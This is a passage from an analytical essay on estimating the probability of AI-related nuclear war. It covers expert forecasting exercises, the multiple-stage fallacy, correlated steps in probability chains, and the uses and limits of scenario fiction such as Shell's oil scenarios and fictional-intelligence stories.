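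The Carnegie Endowment ran the most detailed stepwise exercise. In 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, regional experts, forecasters and other researchers attended workshops on hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could pass through five further thresholds:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
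3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

AI was not one of the thresholds. Participants could include shortcuts, such as a jump from the initial crisis straight to a strike on the United States, so there were 16 possible routes to the last threshold.

For one of the Chinese crises, the highest and lowest estimates of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. According to Carnegie, if the crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate implied a strike after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

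Multiplication explains part of this, since a tenfold difference at each of five steps becomes a 100,000-fold difference over the whole chain. But the two most extreme answers would have to differ by an average factor of about 10,000 per step, which is much more than a difference in caution.

The participants were also more confident than they sounded. In discussion they stressed how uncertain escalation was, but their estimates implied that any war reaching the last threshold had a 70 to 75 percent chance of following the route they rated most likely. If all 16 routes were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 6 percent. Participants also disagreed about which route was most likely, with at least five different choices for every crisis. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was almost certain that a war reaching the last threshold would jump straight to an attack on a US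 state, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn.

Some of these numbers may not reflect what participants believed. Several had never worked with conditional probabilities and still struggled after practising. Participants also had to estimate each step to the next threshold but could leave out the shortcuts, which may have made step-by-step escalation look more likely than they thought it was. Each workshop dealt with a different adversary, a choice Carnegie regrets, so it is hard to separate differences between countries from differences between groups of participants.

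The exercise did lead Carnegie to make one practical recommendation, more work on preventing early alerts. By the participants' estimates, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that it would do so before the additional deaths reached 100. But when organisers asked participants how to reduce the likelihood of the step that mattered most in their own forecasts, many struggled to answer, and Carnegie suspects that participants mostly offered ideas they already had.

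### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump's campaign would have to survive and assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about 2 percent

Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky cites the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a very small number. This method can make almost anything look unlikely. Suppose a woman's trip to work has ten steps, such as waking up, finding her keys and catching a train. If she cautiously gives each step a 90 percent chance, multiplying these gives only a 35 percent chance that she gets there. If she actually arrives on 98 days out of 100, the average probability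 of each step must be about 99.8 percent.

People who have learned about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to write numbers that high. The article *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with prediction markets, which gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the nomination in late March 2016. That required roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the party convention. Both figures might have sounded rash to someone who had not seen the market price. The article adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a misleading chain more convincing, because multiplying seems like the right correction.

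In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky regards the failure to use conditional probabilities as the most important mistake. He suspects that Silver judged Trump's chances at the later stages using his 2015 beliefs about Trump. Silver needed to imagine that Trump had already survived the earlier stages and proved a much stronger candidate than expected.

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating an optional step as essential. Scoblic's forecast for London assumed that NATO or Russia would use nuclear weapons only after at least 100 soldiers had died in fighting between them. He gave that fighting a 5 percent chance within a year and nuclear war a 25 percent chance if it happened, which gives 1.25 percent. But he also thought that if a nuclear exchange did occur, there was a 5 percent chance it would begin without conventional fighting first. Including those cases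 raises his figure to about 1.3 percent. If half of all nuclear exchanges began that way, including them would double the estimate.

Defenders of stepwise forecasts reply that the chain rule of probability is a theorem, so multiplying stages can't itself be a fallacy. If the product is too low, at least one of the probabilities must be too low or the list must omit other routes. Someone who thinks a forecast is too low should identify the faulty probability or the missing route. Trump's victory is also weak evidence against the method, because even a perfect forecaster would see a few events happen that they had given a 2 percent chance.

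Stepwise methods do not always give low probabilities. Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental false alarms has a median of 0.9 percent a year for the United States and Russia alone, more than three times the annual rate implied by the experts' direct estimate for all causes of nuclear catastrophe. The model's estimate may be too high or the experts' too low, but the model's many steps did not drive its result towards zero.

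### Steps that share a cause

The most serious way to underestimate the probability that a chain of decisions involving AI ends in nuclear use is to ignore a cause that affects every step. Suppose an analyst considers four decisions: leaders accept an AI warning, raise the alert level, prepare a strike and order it. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that these leaders defer to AI advice. If they do, each step has a probability of 0.9. If they don't, each step has a probability of 0.2.

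The correct calculation treats the two kinds of leader separately:

P(all four) = 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.198, or about 20 percent

An analyst who overlooks the connection might work out the average probability of each step and multiply the averages:

average for one step = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

0.41⁴ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percent

The second answer is too low by a factor of seven, although 0.41 is the right average for every step. The mistake is to keep using it after the earlier steps have happened. Leaders who have accepted the AI's warning are more likely to be the kind who defer to it, and each further step makes this more likely still:

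| Step | Chance that leaders defer, before this step | Probability of this step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning | 30% | 0.41 |
| Raise the alert level | 66% | 0.66 |
| Prepare a strike | 90% | 0.83 |
| Order the strike | 97% | 0.88 |

Multiplying the last column gives 20 percent again. Under these assumptions, 88 percent is the right probability that leaders order a nuclear strike once they have done everything else the AI advised. Many people would find it hard to write down a number that high, and the later probabilities may look reckless without this background.

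Starting with the shared cause is usually easier. The analyst estimates how likely leaders are to defer, then estimates the four steps once for leaders who defer and once for leaders who don't. This also shows that the total depends most on the chance of deference. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 30, the total would fall from 20 to about 7 percent. Evidence about how officials treat AI advice under pressure would therefore be more useful than a long debate about any one step.

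One step can also make later ones less likely. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, roughly 15 percent of participants said an accidental nuclear explosion would lower their estimate of the chance of a later catastrophe, because it might frighten governments into acting. Similarly, leaders who discover that an AI warning was false may check the next one much more carefully. Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps would then give too high a figure.

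The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study for the US Department of Defense, warns that estimates must account for interactions between types of scenario. An accident and a misinformed decision can be part of the same war, for example. The study also asks analysts to include every type of scenario they can think of, to avoid underestimating the risk. A 2024 National Academies report set a stricter standard, that a reliable analysis should in principle describe every way the outcome could come about. No published forecast of AI-related nuclear war comes close to meeting that standard.

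### Do the numbers give false precision?

Some specialists think nobody should put a number on the probability of nuclear war. Scoblic quotes James Acton, a physicist who has studied nuclear escalation for more than 15 years and generally favours forecasting, as calling the probability "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude". An official who reads "0.067 percent" may assume that someone has measured it, as an actuary measures the risk of a house fire. Scoblic also worries that such a small number will lead officials to decide they can ignore the danger.

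The usual reply is that verbal forecasts contain the same guesses but make them harder to see. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

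Leaders already use such estimates. In autumn 2022, US intelligence reportedly judged that Russia had a 50 percent chance of using nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment cites this as evidence that probability estimates influence policy, since the warning apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to deter Moscow. Russia withdrew its troops across the Dnipro River that November before Ukraine could surround them, so nobody can score the estimate.

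Explicit numbers also let other people find mistakes. Williams and colleagues had to discard inconsistent answers from 50 of their 151 participants. Some participants, for example, gave nuclear catastrophe a higher probability if an event happened, and also if it didn't, than they gave it overall. This is impossible because the overall probability must lie between the other two. The discarded answers made up fewer than 5 percent of the total, but readers could easily have missed the same contradiction in an essay.

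This reply justifies writing down a number but not trusting it. If informed people differ by a factor of a million, their median is a poor guide to the true risk, and giving it to two decimal places is misleading. Carnegie recommends rounding to one significant figure, or to the nearest power of ten, and showing decision-makers the range of individual estimates. A defence minister would learn more from "our advisers' estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, and they disagree mainly about whether leaders would trust the warning" than from either "0.7 percent" or "a real possibility".

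## What can scenarios show, if not how likely something is?

A scenario can show that a path to nuclear war is conceivable, expose an assumption that planners had not noticed, and give them a crisis to rehearse. It can't show that the path is likely, because the author chose the ending. Most defenders of scenarios accept this but argue that planning needs imagination as well as probabilities. Their favourite example comes from the oil industry.

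### Oil scenarios at Shell

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell from 1971 to 1981, argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Most forecasts assume that the future will resemble the present, so managers learn to trust them in stable years and are still relying on them just before a major change.

Wack's early scenarios were no help. For France, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, to get four possible futures. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range of outcomes, but top managers could not work out what to do with it. Wack decided he had to separate what was still uncertain from what past events had already determined. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict that the river will flood downstream within days. In the oil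 market, demand was growing fast, while the exporters with the largest reserves had little use for more income, so Wack's team concluded that supply would tighten and prices would rise.

In September 1972 the team presented scenarios of an oil shock in 1975, along with others in which the shock never came. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, showed how much would have to go right. Companies would have to find enough oil in every region, exporters would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30 percent chance of yielding enough. If there were five independent regions, the chance that all of them would do so is:

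0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24 percent

Wack used the conjunction rule to make a comforting story less convincing. Someone could likewise list everything that has to keep going right for AI in NC3 never to contribute to a disaster, which would make that story less convincing too.

The oil embargo came in October 1973. Shell (2013) later described its decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Wack's more modest account is that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations, and that only the embargo convinced the last doubters. Other organizations have the same difficulty, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026).

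For 1973 Wack added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrived five or fifteen years late. He did not believe in either, but they let Shell estimate how much it would regret preparing too early. A defence ministry could similarly use a scenario in which no false warning ever comes to estimate what it would lose by requiring officers to check every AI warning against the original data.

Shell's success is weak evidence that planning can work without probabilities. Wack thought the oil shock was the most likely outcome in 1972 and inevitable by 1973, so he was using scenarios to get managers to take a forecast seriously. He also had figures for reserves and demand, and nothing comparable exists for nuclear war. A company that prepared for a shock that never came would also have little reason to publish an account of it.

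### Imagination and bounds

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Scoblic quotes the remark in support of scenarios, but Schelling was explaining the value of war games, in which an opponent can make a move that a player had not considered. A story by a single author has no such opponent, so Johnson's Chinese leaders can do only what Johnson thought of, although they may still surprise his readers.

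Tversky and Kahneman also accepted scenarios as a way to set bounds on a probability. A single scenario can set a lower bound. If an analyst can defend a probability of 0.1 percent for one flash war scenario, the probability of any AI-related nuclear war must be at least 0.1 percent.

An upper bound on the probability of nuclear war by a class of routes requires a step that every route in the class must include. If that step is a severe crisis, for example, and the chance of one in the next ten years is 20 percent, then the chance of war by any of those routes in that period is at most 20 percent. Such steps are hard to find, however. Even a severe crisis may not be necessary, because a false alarm could lead to war on an otherwise quiet day.

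### Fictional intelligence

August Cole and Peter Singer wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a future war between the United States and China, with endnotes on the real technology behind it. They call this kind of writing "fictional intelligence", or FICINT. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, they set rules for it. The story must take place in the real world, no more than a generation or two ahead, and every technology in it must already exist or be in development. People must behave as real people would, plans must go wrong, and the author must cite sources.

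Some advocates of fictional scenarios give three reasons for using them. Characters can lead a reader through an unfamiliar subject, emotion moves people to act, and officials who ignore a long report may finish a good story. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised the US government on cybersecurity, opened its 182-page 2020 report with a short story to draw in such readers. The story's main character is a congressional staffer writing legislation after a huge cyberattack on Washington, and congressional staff were among the people the commission most wanted to reach.

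These are good reasons to expect that people will read a story and respond to it, but they don't show that the story is likely, and an emotional response could make a reader worse at judging its likelihood. The rule about technology also covers only part of the plot. As with the notes to *Artificial Escalation*, sources for the machines don't show that leaders would make the decisions in the story.

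Cole and Singer allow that FICINT can sometimes be "an act of prediction". But when the news site Defense One (2026) launched a series of such stories, Singer described them as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking about today and tomorrow".

### Can an invented war support a theory?

Johnson wrote the 2030 flash war and its companion story about a drone swarm to examine the stability–instability paradox, an old puzzle in nuclear strategy. Two rivals that can destroy each other have strong reasons to avoid all-out war, but they may feel safer starting small fights. On the "red-line" view, which Johnson regards as dominant, the risk that a small fight will grow into all-out nuclear war is negligible. On the "brinkmanship" view, every small fight carries some risk of nuclear escalation that nobody can fully control.

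Johnson writes that his stories "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind the red-line view. He acknowledges that the method's hypotheses are not falsifiable, that authors tend to share the assumptions of the people around them, and that they often treat new technology as if it were magic. He also asks writers to explore paths on which a crisis calms down as well as paths on which it escalates. But both of his own stories end in nuclear use, and neither has an alternative version that ends peacefully.

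Despite these cautions, Johnson treats the stories as more than illustrations. He concludes that the article "finds support" for the brinkmanship view and that the stories add to the evidence on the paradox. Elsewhere he credits them with "offering foresight into the probability of future AI-enabled war".

Evidence supports one theory over another if it is more likely to turn up when that theory is true. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

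new odds = old odds × P(evidence if brinkmanship is right) / P(evidence if red-line is right)

Johnson could have written a coherent story about escalation whichever view was right, so the fact that he wrote one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't change the odds. Another author could write an equally coherent story in which Beijing watches the American bomber and does nothing, as it did when two B-52s crossed its air defence zone in 2013, but that story wouldn't support the red-line view either.

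Johnson's stories show a possible gap in the red-line view, which assumes that leaders can tell when a fight is becoming too dangerous and stop in time. In the flash war, leaders have minutes to decide and an adviser whose reasoning they can't inspect. Anyone who holds the red-line view has to explain what would stop the escalation. There may be good answers, such as the time a missile takes to arrive.

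A defender of Johnson could also point out that the brinkmanship view makes the modest claim that the risk is never zero, and one conceivable path is relevant to that claim. Better evidence is scarce, because no two nuclear powers have used AI in a war against each other, and most case studies of the paradox cover only India and Pakistan or the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson may also use "support" to mean only that the brinkmanship view makes sense of the stories.

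This is a reasonable defence of the stories, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. Few strategists believe that the risk is exactly zero. Strategists disagree about its size, and a path can be conceivable whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. In the notes, Johnson cites Bryan Early and Victor Asal's study of real conflicts to support the view that small fights carry a risk of escalation. Research of that kind could show that the risk is more than negligible.

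### What scenario exercises achieve

Scoblic followed his 2023 survey of nuclear experts with a one-day online workshop for 20 of them. Four teams of five each imagined a different version of 2043, with either more or less political polarization in the United States and either more or less international cooperation on climate change. Afterwards, the median participant rated the exercise 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but few said it had changed their opinions about future nuclear dangers.

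Scoblic thinks the direct question missed something. One participant who reported little change also wrote, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind." A new idea can be valuable even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion that day. However, the participants had volunteered, so they were probably more sympathetic to the method than other experts, and nobody checked whether they later did anything differently.

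There is little controlled research on scenario planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgment, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. In another, psychology students became more confident than a control group. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described.

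Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts who were advising US transport agencies on real investments over the next 30 years, such as highways and rail lines. In each workshop, the researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios. The experts gave their advice before reading their scenario, again after spending a morning on it, and in most cases once more after hearing about all the scenarios.

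At a US port, 71 percent of the judgments changed after the morning session. When a group thought an investment would be useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes favoured that investment, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. When a group thought an investment would be wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall.

The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so receiving one was no reason to think it would come true, yet they moved their advice towards whatever suited it. The same could happen to anyone who reads a single war story. The experts may also have had better reasons for changing their advice, since a morning's discussion could teach them something about a railway that holds in any future. There was also no control group, so some answers may have changed because people were answering for a second time.

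Hearing about all the scenarios barely changed the experts' average confidence, which stayed at about 81 percent. At a federal agency, it did make 27 experts more willing to keep their options open, and the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 percent. A similar effect in nuclear policy might be a preference for safeguards that work against several kinds of false warning. However, none of these experiments was about war or tested whether people's predictions improved.

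### Fiction's influence on policy

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a US military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it that June and, by the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in could really happen. A week later the general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. It gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems. Congress cut back that role in 1987.

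The film's plot was mostly wrong, since no American computer had the power to launch missiles by itself. But Reagan asked only about the break-in, which officials could investigate without deciding how likely the rest of the plot was. Raising a question that can be investigated in this way is probably the best way for fiction to influence policy. The film prompted the inquiry but was not evidence for its result, and the directive's merits would have been the same if Reagan had got the idea from a memo.

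Cole and Singer report that *Ghost Fleet* had more effect on policy than any of their non-fiction. More than 75 military and government organizations, including the White House and the CIA, invited them to speak about it. They also say that an admiral's reading of the novel led to an investigation of a real weakness it described, and that the US Navy named a $3.6 billion programme for uncrewed ships after the book.

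Most of this evidence comes from the authors, who also run a company that sells this kind of storytelling. A borrowed name is weak evidence that policy changed, but invitations on that scale show that officials were interested. The demand has continued. Singer's *Useful Fiction* lists a story for US Special Operations Command dated June 2026.

Johnson uses the same novel as a warning that fiction can reinforce what a group already believes. He notes that US think tanks cited *Ghost Fleet* when they urged President Obama to speed up the shift of American attention to Asia. Cole and Singer quote two scholars who thought the novel might persuade readers more effectively than conventional arguments. If so, an equally gripping novel with a mistaken premise might persuade them too.

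### From a story to checkable questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios cover the distant future but are too broad to act on. The best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments were 30 percent more accurate than CIA analysts with access to secret information, but forecasts for three to five years ahead are hardly better than guesses. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore turn each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest whether the world is moving towards it.

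Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI make nuclear war more likely?" fails. Johnson's flash war could produce questions like these:

| Step in the story | Early question |
|---|---|
| Both countries connect AI advisers to NC3 | Will either government confirm by the end of 2028 that an AI system recommends responses to nuclear warnings? |
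| An incident occurs near Taiwan | Will a collision or gunfire sink a Chinese or Taiwanese government vessel by the end of 2027? |
| It passes Beijing's threshold | If so, will China announce a blockade of Taiwan within seven days? |
| Leaders follow the system's advice | Will an official inquiry find by the end of 2028 that either country's forces opened fire because of a false AI report? |
| US leaders order nuclear use | None |

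A useful question has different likely answers depending on whether the story is on its way. Suppose a reader gives the flash war a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that a government would confirm such an AI system in 60 percent of the futures that lead to the war and in 15 percent of the others. If a government does confirm it, the chance of the war becomes:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.15) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percent

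If neither government does so by the deadline, the chance falls to just under 1 percent.

An answer that people already expected is much less informative. For a scenario of a "triumphant" China in 2050, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. It grew by about 5 percent, but hardly anyone had expected 10, so the result was weak evidence about 2050. Correct details can mislead in the same way. In one story from Scoblic's workshop, published in November 2023, Donald Trump wins the 2024 election and withdraws from the Paris climate agreement again, both of which happened. Russia also captures Kyiv in mid-2025, which did not happen. Trump's victory was close to an even bet in 2023, so it is no reason to believe the story's later chapters about conflict between Israel and Iran in the 2040s.

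Fixing the questions in advance also guards against confirmation bias, because people who have imagined a scenario tend to interpret new events as signs of it. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version of the method used on Foretell, a forecasting site. But the method works best for the early steps of a war scenario. The president's decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the most doubtful steps in Johnson's scenario, has no early sign that forecasters could score.

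### Rules for writers and readers

Writers could make their stories much less misleading without making them dull. They should state whether a story is a rehearsal, an argument or a forecast, and mark its essential steps. They should also write a version in which escalation stops. In Johnson's story, Chinese leaders could spend the five minutes from 07:45 asking for the satellite images, find no sign of an American strike force and decide to wait. Because the two versions can't both happen, a reader who gives waiting a 60 percent chance can give the attack no more than 40 percent.

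Before reading a scenario, readers should write down how likely they think its outcome alone is, for example the chance that the United States or China uses a nuclear weapon against the other by the end of 2039. Afterwards they should estimate the probability of both the full story and the outcome, and check that the story's is no higher, as the conjunction rule requires. If their estimate for the outcome has risen, say from 1 to 3 percent, they should be able to name the fact that raised it.

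Researchers have tested some of these habits, though not on stories about AI and nuclear war:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State the story's purpose | Apparently untested |
| Mark the essential steps and estimate each one | Mixed results for accuracy in other subjects |
| Write the version in which escalation stops | Apparently untested; experts who saw several scenarios chose more flexible plans but were no less confident |
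| Judge the bare outcome before reading | Untested in this form; estimating one part first reduced errors in Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack question |
| Count cases instead of giving percentages | Reduced errors in the same question |
| Turn the story into dated questions | Good results for short-term political forecasts, but none for nuclear war |

Estimating an outcome's likelihood before reading the story could also backfire. The first estimate may act as an anchor, as the starting numbers did in Plous's surveys about nuclear war, so a reader who learns something important from the story may raise the estimate too little. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups the same war story and asking only one of them for an estimate beforehand.
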